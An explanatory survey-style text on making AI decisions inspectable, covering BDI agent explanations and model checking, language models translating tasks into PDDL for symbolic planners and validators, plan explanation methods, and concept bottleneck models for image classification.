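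Winikoff's 2026 paper adds questions of the form "why this instead of that?" If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer is only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The algorithm leaves out whatever the two options have in common, such as the wish for kitchen coffee. If the questioner does not name an alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for every alternative that was possible at that point.

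Valuings need more care than the other parts. In the basic version, the algorithm infers that the agent preferred the option it chose over the others available. But an interpreter might take the first plan in the file, and the explanation would still report a preference. Winikoff notes that designers can add explicit values to the tree, which allows more precise answers. Even then, a valuing is the real reason only if the interpreter uses those values to choose.

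An explanation can also come at the wrong moment. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a kitchen robot that a user sends to put dirty cups in the dishwasher. It first goes to the dishwasher and opens the door, because it can't do that with its hands full. For every action, the robot stores a list of actions that the user would expect next. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so that it doesn't repeat the explanation later. It builds the explanation from the conditions attached to its current plan and to the larger plans that contain it. People in a small survey rated this kind of content highly.

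Sometimes the person asking and the agent disagree about the facts. Louise Dennis and Nir Oren propose treating explanation as a dialogue in which each party has its own version of the trace and reveals it piece by piece, until they find a difference or conclude that there is none. Suppose the nurse walked down the corridor a minute earlier and found it empty. She asks why the robot did not use P1, and learns that it did not believe the corridor was clear. She asks why not, and learns that the camera module reported an obstacle. The disagreement is therefore about an observation and not about the plan, so an engineer would start by checking the camera.

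### Checking decisions before the agent runs

Because a BDI agent makes its decisions in a small symbolic program, engineers can examine what it would do in situations it has not yet met, as well as explain what it has already done. One method is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to BDI agents in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They aimed to prove only that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, because proving that nothing bad would ever happen would have required a model of the whole environment.

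One of their agents controls a car's speed, and the property they stated was

□(A accelerate → B safe)

Here □ means "at every moment", A means that the agent performs an action, and B means that it believes something. The property is that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The agent's decisions depend on four yes-or-no inputs: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. Dennis and colleagues let the checker supply any of the 16 combinations each time the inputs can change. These include odd ones that a faulty sensor could report, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. The checker found no sequence of inputs that violated the property.

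The checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the actual agent program on a special virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and try another branch. Engineers therefore don't risk verifying a simplified model and then installing something slightly different. An older approach, which *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes as inefficient, translated AgentSpeak programs into the input language of a general-purpose checker. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that AJPF runs before deployment, so it does not slow the robot down. It also suggests translating the logical properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can check that engineers have proved the right properties.

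The main drawback is computing time. Dennis and colleagues also checked code for satellites that fly in formation. With no thruster failures, they needed ten seconds and 33 states to show that a satellite would eventually believe it was in position, provided that its requests for a route succeeded and the routes worked. When they allowed any of three thrusters to break, proving a weaker property took 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes. To prove a stronger property, about recovering from a fault, they had to assume that only one thruster could break. Every additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so 20 inputs give more than a million. These times come from a laptop of that period. Faster computers would shorten them, but the doubling limits how many more inputs they could handle.

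The checking found real faults in code that had already been through simulation and tests on physical hardware. For example, the satellite had no plan for what to do if it learned that a thruster had broken after it had already aborted its manoeuvre, or that a repaired thruster had broken again. Dennis and colleagues wrote extra plans for these cases.

The delivery robot has a similar fault. In cycle 3 it has arrived at the ward, so P3 already applies, but the medicine is still on board. BDI interpreters can run several intentions side by side, and if the interpreter started P3 at this point, the robot would return to the pharmacy without delivering anything. The fault doesn't appear in the trace because the interpreter finished P2 first. A model checker would try both orders and find that one violates □(A drive_back → B delivered). Adding "delivered" to the conditions of P3 would fix the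 fault.

### Where the proof stops

Every property in these examples is about what the agent believes, and proving something about the world takes further assumptions. Dennis and colleagues show this with a rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes it has seen a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find someone, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the motors take it where it believes it is going, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has already searched.

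The car has the same limit. Its belief "safe" comes from a separate calculation based on the speeds, positions and braking limits of both cars. Other researchers had proved that drivers who obey that calculation do not collide. But if the radar misjudges the gap, the car can accelerate into the vehicle in front while still satisfying the verified property.

The proof is still useful because it rules out one source of accidents and makes explicit what engineers have to establish about the others. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), for example, AJPF checks that an inspection robot's decision program keeps to a written contract, as one part of verifying the whole robot. But real sensors are never perfect, so engineers cannot fully justify the assumption that they always work. Dennis and colleagues hoped to replace this assumption with probabilities. For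 example, if sensors and actions were each reliable 98% of the time, it might be possible to prove that the agent avoids states it believes to be bad in 97% of cases.

Perception also discards information. The satellites have a software layer that turns a measurement such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into a statement such as "the thruster is broken". If a neural network does this for the delivery robot's camera, the log will show the same "clear(corridor)" whether the network's confidence was 51% or 99%, unless the designer adds a belief about confidence.

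### What the designer did not foresee

In most BDI systems, as Agiollo and Omicini note, people write the plans in advance and the agent only chooses among them. If a trolley blocks the corridor and the yard floods, the delivery robot has no plan that applies. It will wait at the pharmacy with the medicine, although a porter would think to phone the ward. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in older rule-based systems, which fail or answer "I don't know" when a question falls outside their rules. Experts can keep adding rules by hand, but this is so slow that the field calls the problem the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

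A robot that stops is easy to notice, but a plan that applies in a situation its author never imagined is a worse problem. If the yard is clear but icy, the conditions of P2 hold and the robot drives out. Its explanation will be accurate, since it did believe that the yard was clear, and the model checker will find no error, because nobody specified a property about ice. Explicit reasons help an investigator find the missing condition only afterwards.

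Plans are at least easier to change than ordinary code. Rao and Georgeff reported that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. Programmers can usually add a plan without touching the existing ones, although plans can still interfere with one another, as happened in P3. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* aims to replace handwritten plans with ones derived by formal logic. This saves labour, but someone still has to describe the environment formally, and if the description leaves out ice, the plans will ignore it.

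### Adding language models to the cycle

Language models have the broad knowledge that plan libraries lack, so researchers have been adding them to BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini's survey sorts this work by whether the learned model serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They say dozens of new frameworks appear every year, and they worry about what they call "eliminativism", in which developers find that a language model performs well alone and drop explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary.

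Bădică and colleagues point out that a language model lacks a conventional agent's database, where a fact added by an operator stays until someone removes it. A statement in a language model's prompt affects only the current session, and retraining the model to change one fact is expensive and alters other things too. A BDI agent that uses a language model for some of its steps can keep a lasting store of beliefs that people can read and correct.

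How much of the agent can still be checked depends on which step the model takes over. Using it for perception does the least harm, because the proofs never covered perception. But the model must choose from a fixed list of possible beliefs. If it can write any sentence into the database, the checker has no finite set of inputs to try.

If the model instead chooses between plans whose conditions already hold, a checker can treat its choice as unpredictable and explore every option. A safety property that holds for all of them will hold whatever the model picks. This arrangement weakens the explanation more than the proof. When both routes are clear and the model picks the corridor, the log can show that P1 and P2 both applied, but it contains no reason for preferring P1.

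Letting a model judge whether a plan's conditions hold is more serious. NatBDI does this with a language-inference model, which checks whether the agent's beliefs entail the conditions. This is more flexible because "the hallway is empty" can count as "the corridor is clear" without a rule that links the two. But the model might also accept "there is a trolley near the corridor entrance" as meaning that the corridor is clear. A checker that treats the model as unpredictable has to allow for that error, so it can no longer prove that the robot enters the corridor only when it believes the corridor is clear.

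If a model writes new plans while the agent is running, the proof no longer covers the agent, because the engineers checked a library that did not contain those plans. The agent could have each new plan checked before using it, but the satellite results suggest that this could take from seconds to more than an hour. A quicker safeguard is a fixed test on each dangerous action, so that "drive(corridor)" never runs unless "clear(corridor)" is in the database, whichever plan calls for it. This protects only against dangers that the designer has listed. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues named guarantees that still hold when an agent learns new plans as a goal for future work, and reported only initial steps towards them.

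Language models can also fill in the record of an agent's reasons. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, define a standard format for recording which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, what justifies each of them and when each was in force. They tried it with SEMAS, a reasoning platform that converts database entries into an agent's beliefs and back, so the agent works from the recorded statements. They also gave the format to language models to see whether it helped them spot contradictions and describe mental states coherently.

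If an agent retrieves a belief from the database and tests it before acting, that belief is part of the decision. A language model can produce a record that looks identical by writing "this belief motivated this intention", but that record deserves less trust because its format does not make the decision depend on the belief. An auditor can check whether the decision depends on the belief by deleting the belief and running the decision again.

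## The case for leaving the plan to a symbolic solver

The hospital robot gets stuck when no plan in its library applies. A symbolic planner needs no library, because it works out a new sequence of actions for each task from a formal description of the problem. In the past, an expert had to write that description, but in a neurosymbolic planner a language model writes some or all of it.

The argument for this design is that it gives each program the job it does best. A language model handles casual requests well. A planner cannot process English, but its plan follows entirely from a file that people can read. An overseer who wonders why a robot is doing something can read the file, change a line and see whether the plan changes as expected.

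### States, actions and goals

PDDL, the notation that these planners read, describes the world as a list of facts. For example, (on c a) means that block C is on block A. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state or removes from it. In PDDL, the action of putting one block on another looks like this:

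```
(:action stack
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
                     (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks, and a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. A robot arm can put ?x on ?y only if ?y is clear and the arm is holding ?x. Afterwards ?x is on ?y, ?x is clear, ?y is no longer clear and the arm is empty.

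Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give the standard definition of a plan. It is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, a_N that starts from an initial state s₀. The preconditions of each action aₜ must hold in the state before it, and the action then produces the next state

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where f applies the action's effects. The goal must hold in the last state.

PDDL divides this information between two files. The domain file holds the general rules, such as the definition of "stack", and the problem file holds the objects, initial state and goal of one task. Balyo and colleagues, who use planning to test video games, point out that hundreds of tests can share one domain file and that a program can read the initial state from the game. The language model then has to translate only the goal.

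### A tower of three blocks

Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. A user asks a robot arm to "stack them in the order A, B, C from the top down". Besides "stack", the arm can pick a block up from the table, put one down on the table, and unstack one block from another. It can lift a block only if its arm is empty and the block is clear. The language model writes this problem file:

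```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The planner returns six actions. A separate, simpler program called a validator then goes through them in order. For each action, it checks that the preconditions hold in the current state and then applies the effects.

| Step | Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
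|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, arm is empty | Arm holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Arm holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, arm is empty | Arm holds B; A and C are on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Arm holds B, C is clear | B is on C; A is on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, arm is empty | Arm holds A; B is on C |
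| 6 | Stack A on B | Arm holds A, B is clear | A is on B and B is on C, so the goal holds |

A patient person could do this check by hand. If the plan had begun by picking up A, the validator would have stopped at that step, because "clear a" is not in the initial state.

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Three blocks and an arm have only 22 possible states, but ten blocks have nearly 59 million arrangements even when the arm is empty, although the problem file is only a few lines longer. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth in general terms. With n objects, the number of possible facts grows roughly as nʳ, where r is the number of objects in a fact (two for "on"), while the number of states can grow as 2 to the power of the number of facts. A language model that translates the problem for a solver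 has to handle the facts but doesn't have to search through the states.

### A valid plan for the wrong tower

Now suppose the language model overlooks "from the top down" and takes A, B, C as the order of building. It writes a different goal:

```
(:goal (and (on b a) (on c b)))
```

The planner again returns six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on A, pick up C, stack C on B. Every precondition holds and the last state satisfies the goal, so the validator approves a tower that is upside down. It checks the plan only against the file, not against the request. Both plans start by picking up C, putting it down and picking up B, so someone watching the arm would notice nothing wrong until the fourth step. Someone who read the goal could spot the mistake before the arm moved.

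Other translation errors are easier to notice. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a problem file about five blocks without showing it an example, it invented a fact called "empty" for the arm and omitted that the bottom block was on the table. A planner can't produce a plan from a file like that, so the user gets an error message and the robot doesn't move.

### Solving, checking and running

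In Liu and colleagues' design, the planner does all the planning. An expert supplies the domain file and one worked example of a translation. GPT-4 writes the problem file, the planner solves it, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English. The researchers tested the system on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. It solved 18 of the blocks tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone solved six. It solved all 20 bartending tasks, and GPT-4 alone solved none. Both failed every task about painting floor tiles, where GPT-4's problem files tended to leave out which tiles were connected. Without the worked example, the system solved no tasks in any domain.

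Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, thought a language model should do more than translate. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a whole plan and a set of critics tests it. For PDDL tasks, the main critic is the validator VAL. If a critic rejects the plan, the model tries again with the critic's feedback, which may be only that the plan failed or a list of every error. Other critics, some of which may be language models, can judge style, but the system releases a plan only after every critic of correctness has accepted it.

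This design can handle requirements that are awkward to write in PDDL, because it needs only a program that can detect a violation. For a travel-planning test, the researchers wrote critics for requirements such as the budget and the variety of attractions. But the model still has to propose a good plan. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 alone produced working plans for about 12% of planning tasks. They then added VAL, which accepted only valid plans. With up to 15 rounds of its feedback, success reached 82% in the blocks domain and 70% in a delivery domain, but only about 10% in a version of the blocks domain with misleading names, where the model rarely proposed anything useful.

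The critics must also be separate from the model. In an earlier graph-colouring experiment, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it answered once, because it rejected correct solutions it had happened to find. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) proposed the same loop for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which planned better than earlier models but often produced an incoherent plan when a task had no solution.

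An LLM-Modulo system can show that a plan works, but not why the model proposed it rather than another valid plan. LLM+P can also explain the choice if it uses a planner that guarantees the lowest cost. The planner chose the plan because no other plan for the problem in the file has a lower cost.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea beyond planning. A language model writes a program in Python, PDDL or the logic language Datalog, with English comments that break the question into smaller ones. A separate interpreter or planner then runs the program to get the answer. If the question is how many cars are in a car park after two join the three already there, the program stores 3 and 2 and adds them. With OpenAI's Codex model, this method scored 72.3% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary chain of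 thought. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points when the model worked out the program's result itself instead of leaving that to the interpreter.

The method did worse on general-knowledge questions, scoring 63.0% against 72.5%. Those questions are often hard because they require knowing the facts, and Codex also made many syntax errors in Datalog. A faithful program can still contain false claims. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The comments in a program also may not match the code that determines the answer, since nothing in the main experiments forced them to.

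### Results since 2025

These early results come from models that could hardly plan. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after testing language models on 360 new tasks written in PDDL, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without any tools, while the best of three leading planners solved 234 within 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced every name with random letters, which makes no difference to a planner, Gemini still solved 231.

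The planners kept some advantages. On tasks about planetary rovers, the best planner solved 34 out of 45 and Gemini solved 16. The planners each used one processor core and typically needed seconds for a task they could solve, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues also had to run VAL on every plan from Gemini to find out which were right. Gemini and VAL together were in effect an LLM-Modulo system with a single round, and the results suggest that a capable model with a validator may now be a better choice than a translator with a planner for some tasks.

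Other studies start from English, as a real user would, and most of their results favour the solver. *PDDLCoder* compared several methods on the same 106 tasks, all using the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash. The model solved 79 tasks by planning directly. It solved 95 when it wrote both PDDL files and left the plan to Fast Downward, revising the files after feedback from a syntax checker, the planner and a second language model. But an older method that also used a planner, with a more rigid sequence of steps, solved only 48, so a solver helps only if the translation is good. The gain also varied by domain. Success rose from 55.6% to 94.4% on satellite tasks, but the model did slightly better alone at sorting rings onto pegs. Direct planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects.

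Jiang, Huang and colleagues found a larger gap with blocks. Gemini 3 Flash solved at most 20% of tasks with 30 blocks as a planner, but scored 100% as a translator, even with 100 blocks. Because the symbolic planner ran out of time on large problems, the researchers also counted a translation as a success if it matched a reference file. The 100% therefore measures only translation, and the planner might have failed to solve some of the translated problems.

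A solver can also compensate for the small size of a language model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to write problem files for the Fast Downward planner. On delivery tasks, the model and planner together scored 78.0%, compared with 56.1% for Claude 4.6 and 42.3% for GPT-5.2 planning alone. On air-travel tasks, they scored 99.0%, about the same as the best models planning alone. These percentages overstate the small model's performance, because its score counts any file the planner could solve, even one that describes the wrong task.

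### What the solver guarantees

Most classical planners are sound, meaning every plan they return is valid for the files. They are usually also complete, meaning they will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. If a complete planner finishes its search without finding a plan, the task is impossible as written, which 15 failures in a row by a language model would not prove. Some planners also guarantee an optimal plan, but this can take much longer. In Liu and colleagues' bartending tasks, a planner with that guarantee solved only 20% within 200 seconds, while a planner without it solved them all.

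These guarantees apply to the world only if the files describe it correctly. Classical planning, as Balyo and colleagues describe it, assumes that only the planned actions change anything, that every action has exactly its listed effects, and that the planner knows the whole state. If a child takes block B away after step 2, the plan for the tower fails, even though it is still valid according to the files. The rules in the domain file can also be wrong. *PDDLCoder* reports that language models often wrote rules that let a robot arm pull a ring out from under another one. A planner that follows those rules will use this impossible move whenever it shortens the plan.

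The validator works through the plan independently, so it protects against faults in the planner's code, but not against errors in the file they both read.

### How often translations are wrong

When models write only the goal, errors are now fairly rare. In Balyo and colleagues' test, half of the 90 goals were impossible to express with the facts in the domain file, and the models were supposed to refuse those. The models, all from 2025, were right 92–96% of the time. Each wrote a formal goal for between two and four of the 45 impossible requests, so the planner would have worked towards something the user had not asked for. The models made many more of these errors before the researchers added to the instructions a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

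Translating a whole problem is harder. *Planetarium* (2024) introduced a test of whether two differently worded problem files describe the same task, which turns both files into graphs and compares them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on this benchmark, language models wrote files with correct syntax more than 96% of the time, but only 24.8–34.2% of the files had the right meaning. The scores for meaning are far below what recent models achieved on blocks, but they show that a planner may be able to read a file that is wrong. The test also needs a correct file for comparison, which a user with a new request does not have.

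Wrong plans can be more common than missing ones. Of *PDDLCoder*'s 11 failures, only two ended without a plan. In the other nine, the planner found a plan that failed in a simulation of the real task. Without the second language model, which reviews each plan, such failures rose to 28. The reviewer receives the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL files, so that it checks the plan against what the user asked for. It catches many errors, but it is itself an opaque network and gives no guarantee.

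Automatic repair carries a similar risk, because a loop that stops as soon as the planner succeeds will accept any file that has a solution, even if the file is false. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the model left out a road between two places. The planner reported that no truck could move, and the model added the road. This was the right repair because the road existed. If it had not, adding it would still have made the problem solvable, and the loop would have stopped with a plan that used a nonexistent road.

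People can catch some of these errors by reading the file, as with the upside-down tower, but this gets harder as the file grows. Jiang, Huang and colleagues give the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, where the request is one sentence but the file has tens of thousands of lines. They propose having the language model write a short program that generates the file. This improved accuracy on large problems, and it should also make checking easier for people, who can read one loop over the even numbers instead of thousands of separate facts.

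### Asking for a different plan

A valid plan can still puzzle the person who asked for it. She might ask why the arm put C on the table instead of straight onto B. Researchers call the alternative she suggests a foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers such questions by adding the foil to the problem as a constraint, planning again and comparing the two plans. If the arm has to put C on B first, the shortest plan takes eight steps instead of six, because the arm must lift C off again before it can put B on C. If the arm has to start by picking up A, no plan exists, because C is on top of A.

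These answers are reliable for the problem as the file describes it, because they come from solving the changed problem. The user can add more constraints until she accepts a plan or decides she prefers her own. But what she learns may not apply to other tasks, because a constraint that produces a good plan from one starting position may produce a bad one from another.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

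Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the user is mistaken about the task. Liu and colleagues' home robot had to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can from the side table. It carried the bottle to the side table, put it down, threw the can away, then picked the bottle up again and took it to the pantry. A user who thinks the robot has two grippers will wonder why it put the bottle down. It would help her to know that the robot has only one gripper, but a list of its reasons for every step would probably not help much.

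Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, built a method on this observation. They criticised earlier explanations as a soliloquy, in which a system justifies a plan by its own description of the task and ignores what the listener believes. Their system also has a formal version of the user's picture, M. It looks for a set of changes E that makes the system's plan π the best one in the corrected picture:

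C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E)

Here C is the cost of the plan and C* is the lowest cost of any plan. The system tells the user only the changes in E and tries to keep them few. If she is also wrong about the colour of the pantry door, the explanation leaves that out because it makes no difference to the plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes studies with map-based planning problems in which people understood such explanations and thought they were necessary.

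The system has to know what the user believes, but it can usually only estimate this. Later versions look for one explanation that works across several possible sets of beliefs. The method also assumes that the system's own description of the task is correct, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states. When a language model is the translator, that assumption is often the weakest point.

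In the case of the upside-down tower, the user's picture has A at the top and the file has C at the top. Under model reconciliation, the system would display a message saying that the goal is to have C on B and B on A, as though she had misunderstood. She would recognize that this was wrong, and the message would show her exactly where the translation went wrong. But if the error were in a domain rule she knew little about, such as how much weight the arm can lift, she might well accept the correction and come to believe the system's incorrect rule.

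## The case for routing predictions through named concepts

A symbolic planner suits tasks that people can write down as facts and rules. Nobody can write rules that turn the pixels of a knee X-ray into a grade of arthritis, so grading needs a neural network. But radiologists know what to look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. A concept bottleneck model has to estimate these features first, then compute the grade from those estimates alone.

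Routing predictions through named concepts lets an expert correct a model in her own terms. If the model detects a bone spur where there is only a smudge, she can set "bone spur" to zero and get the grade it would give without one. She can't do this with an ordinary network. A probe might show that its hidden states contain information about bone spurs, but she would not know which numbers to change to remove only the spur.

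*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the old idea of routing predictions through named concepts its modern form. Earlier versions had performed worse than networks trained to go straight from image to answer. The researchers tested their version on about 36,000 knee X-rays, with ten concepts assessed by radiologists, and on about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

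### A robin in the shade

The model has two parts. An encoder g takes the input x and returns a list of concept values ĉ, and a predictor f computes the answer ŷ from that list:

ĉ = g(x)
ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder is usually a large image network, while the predictor can be very simple, such as the bird model's one weighted sum per species. To convert an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and train each neuron to match its concept.

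Suppose a small model has to decide whether a photograph shows a European robin, using three concepts:

| Concept | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Long bill | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Brown back | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

These add up to −0.7, and a fixed bias of −1 brings the score s to −1.7. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns this into a probability of about 0.15, so the model classifies the bird as not a robin. The bird is actually a robin with its breast in shadow. A birdwatcher who notices this sets "red breast" to 1, which raises that term from 0.3 to 3, the score to 1.0 and the probability to about 0.73. If she also corrects the value for the bill, which is short on a robin, the probability reaches 0.94.

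As with the bank's scorecard, she could have calculated the first change in advance, because raising the value by 0.9 at a weight of 3 adds 2.7 to the score.

Correcting a concept's value in the model is different from changing the thing it describes. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may be such good evidence of arthritis that correcting its value makes the model's grade more accurate, but making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis. A patient can learn from the concepts what her grade depends on, but not which treatment would help.

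### Training the two parts

Training needs examples with labels for both the concepts and the answer. The task loss L_Y measures the error in the answer, and the concept loss L_C measures the errors in the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

- **Independent:** train g to predict the true concepts from pictures, and separately train f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
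- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the values that g produces.
- **Joint:** train both at once to minimise L_Y + λL_C.

In joint training, λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. With a standard loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), the robin photograph has a task loss of about 1.9 and a concept loss of about 4.8, mostly from the breast and the bill. At λ = 1, the concept errors make up most of the total. At λ = 0.01, they add only 0.05, so training will make a concept value less accurate if this improves the species prediction. The model is an ordinary network when λ is near zero and behaves like the sequential version when λ is very large.

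The training method also affects how well corrections work. Suppose many birds stand in shadow, so that g gives a true red breast only 0.5 on average. A sequential predictor learns to treat 0.5 as strong evidence, so it may give the concept too much weight when someone enters a 1. An independent predictor has learned from ones and zeros, so it handles the correction properly but is less suited to the 0.5 it normally gets. The X-ray results are consistent with this, since the independent model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections and better once all ten concepts were correct.

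Correcting the concepts in a jointly trained model can fail to improve its predictions or even make them worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. On the birds, the joint model came closest to an ordinary network (19.9% errors against 17.5%, with 24% for the other two versions), but it was the only version that corrections did not improve. Its predictor took raw scores instead of probabilities, so the researchers had to choose a raw score to stand for "yes". Giving it probabilities made corrections work but raised its errors to 22.4%.

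### What named concepts gain

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the model's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. A program, rather than a radiologist, supplied the correct values from the labels. Most of those labels came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say this would need to be shown in careful studies with people.

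The bird results are better than real use would produce. The researchers had cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, that label was applied to every crow. In real use, birdwatchers make mistakes and birds of the same species vary. It also took several corrections to get a large gain, partly because the program chose which concepts to correct at random.

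On the X-rays, corrections helped less when the predictor was a single weighted sum than when it was a small three-layer network, though the two were about equally accurate before the corrections. This is a drawback for anyone who wants the predictor to be readable too, because the weighted sum is easier to read. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* also compares the bottleneck with probes trained afterwards to find the same concepts in an ordinary network. The probes got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck, and also did worse on the X-rays. If experts already know which concepts matter, it seems better to train for them than to hope the network learns them anyway.

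Concepts can also protect a model from mistakes like the husky classifier's reliance on snow, which post-hoc explanations revealed. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that all the black-billed cuckoos, for instance, stood on forest paths. In the test pictures they changed the backgrounds, placing the cuckoos in coffee shops. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the concept models. Many species have black wings, so the training pictures showed black wings against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor clue to the concept. This benefit depends on the concepts, because if "black wings" had appeared only on forest paths, the encoder could have made the same mistake.

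Finally, a bottleneck can make learning easier. On the X-rays, a sequential model with a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network with all of it. Koh and colleagues sketch a reason using a simple linear problem with d input numbers and k concepts. With a lot of data, the bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 4 and σ_C² = 1, this is 1.4/5, or 0.28. The bottleneck helps most when a few clean concepts summarise a large and messy input. The bird data offered no such advantage, and there the ordinary network and the joint model were more accurate at every amount of data.

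### Concepts with more room in them

A fixed list of concepts will usually leave out something useful. A side channel can carry the missing information to the predictor, but Koh and colleagues warn that this interferes with corrections. If the side channel also carries information about the red breast, setting "red breast" to 1 changes only part of what the predictor receives about it.

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) describes a way to widen the concepts instead. For each concept, the network produces two lists of numbers, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. It mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

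concept embedding = p × (present) + (1 − p) × (absent)

For the shaded robin, p is 0.1, so nine-tenths of the mixture comes from the "absent" list. A birdwatcher who corrects the concept replaces the mixture with the "present" list. A method called RandInt prepares the predictor for this by making random corrections of the same kind during training.

Representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score improves accuracy. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an embedding model identified 79.9% of the birds, against 75.2% for a standard concept bottleneck and 82.5% for an ordinary network. But a reader who sees "red breast: 0.9" no longer sees everything the predictor gets. The numbers behind that label could also describe the shade of red or the branch the bird is sitting on, which increases the scope for concept leakage.

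### Concepts without expert labels

The bird model needed labels for 112 concepts, and most fields have no comparable labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer designs avoid the expense of collecting them. A language model such as ChatGPT first lists concepts for the task, such as "the object is round". A vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text together, then gives each picture a value for each concept. It can measure how well the picture matches the phrase, or answer a question such as "is it true that the object is orange?" Developers can use the values to train an ordinary concept bottleneck or feed them straight to a predictor.

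These models predict about as well as models with expert labels, or better, but their concepts are less accurate, which undermines the point of having concepts. If a model scores "orange" at 0.9 for a red apple, the user learns which number went into the decision but is misled about what is in the picture.

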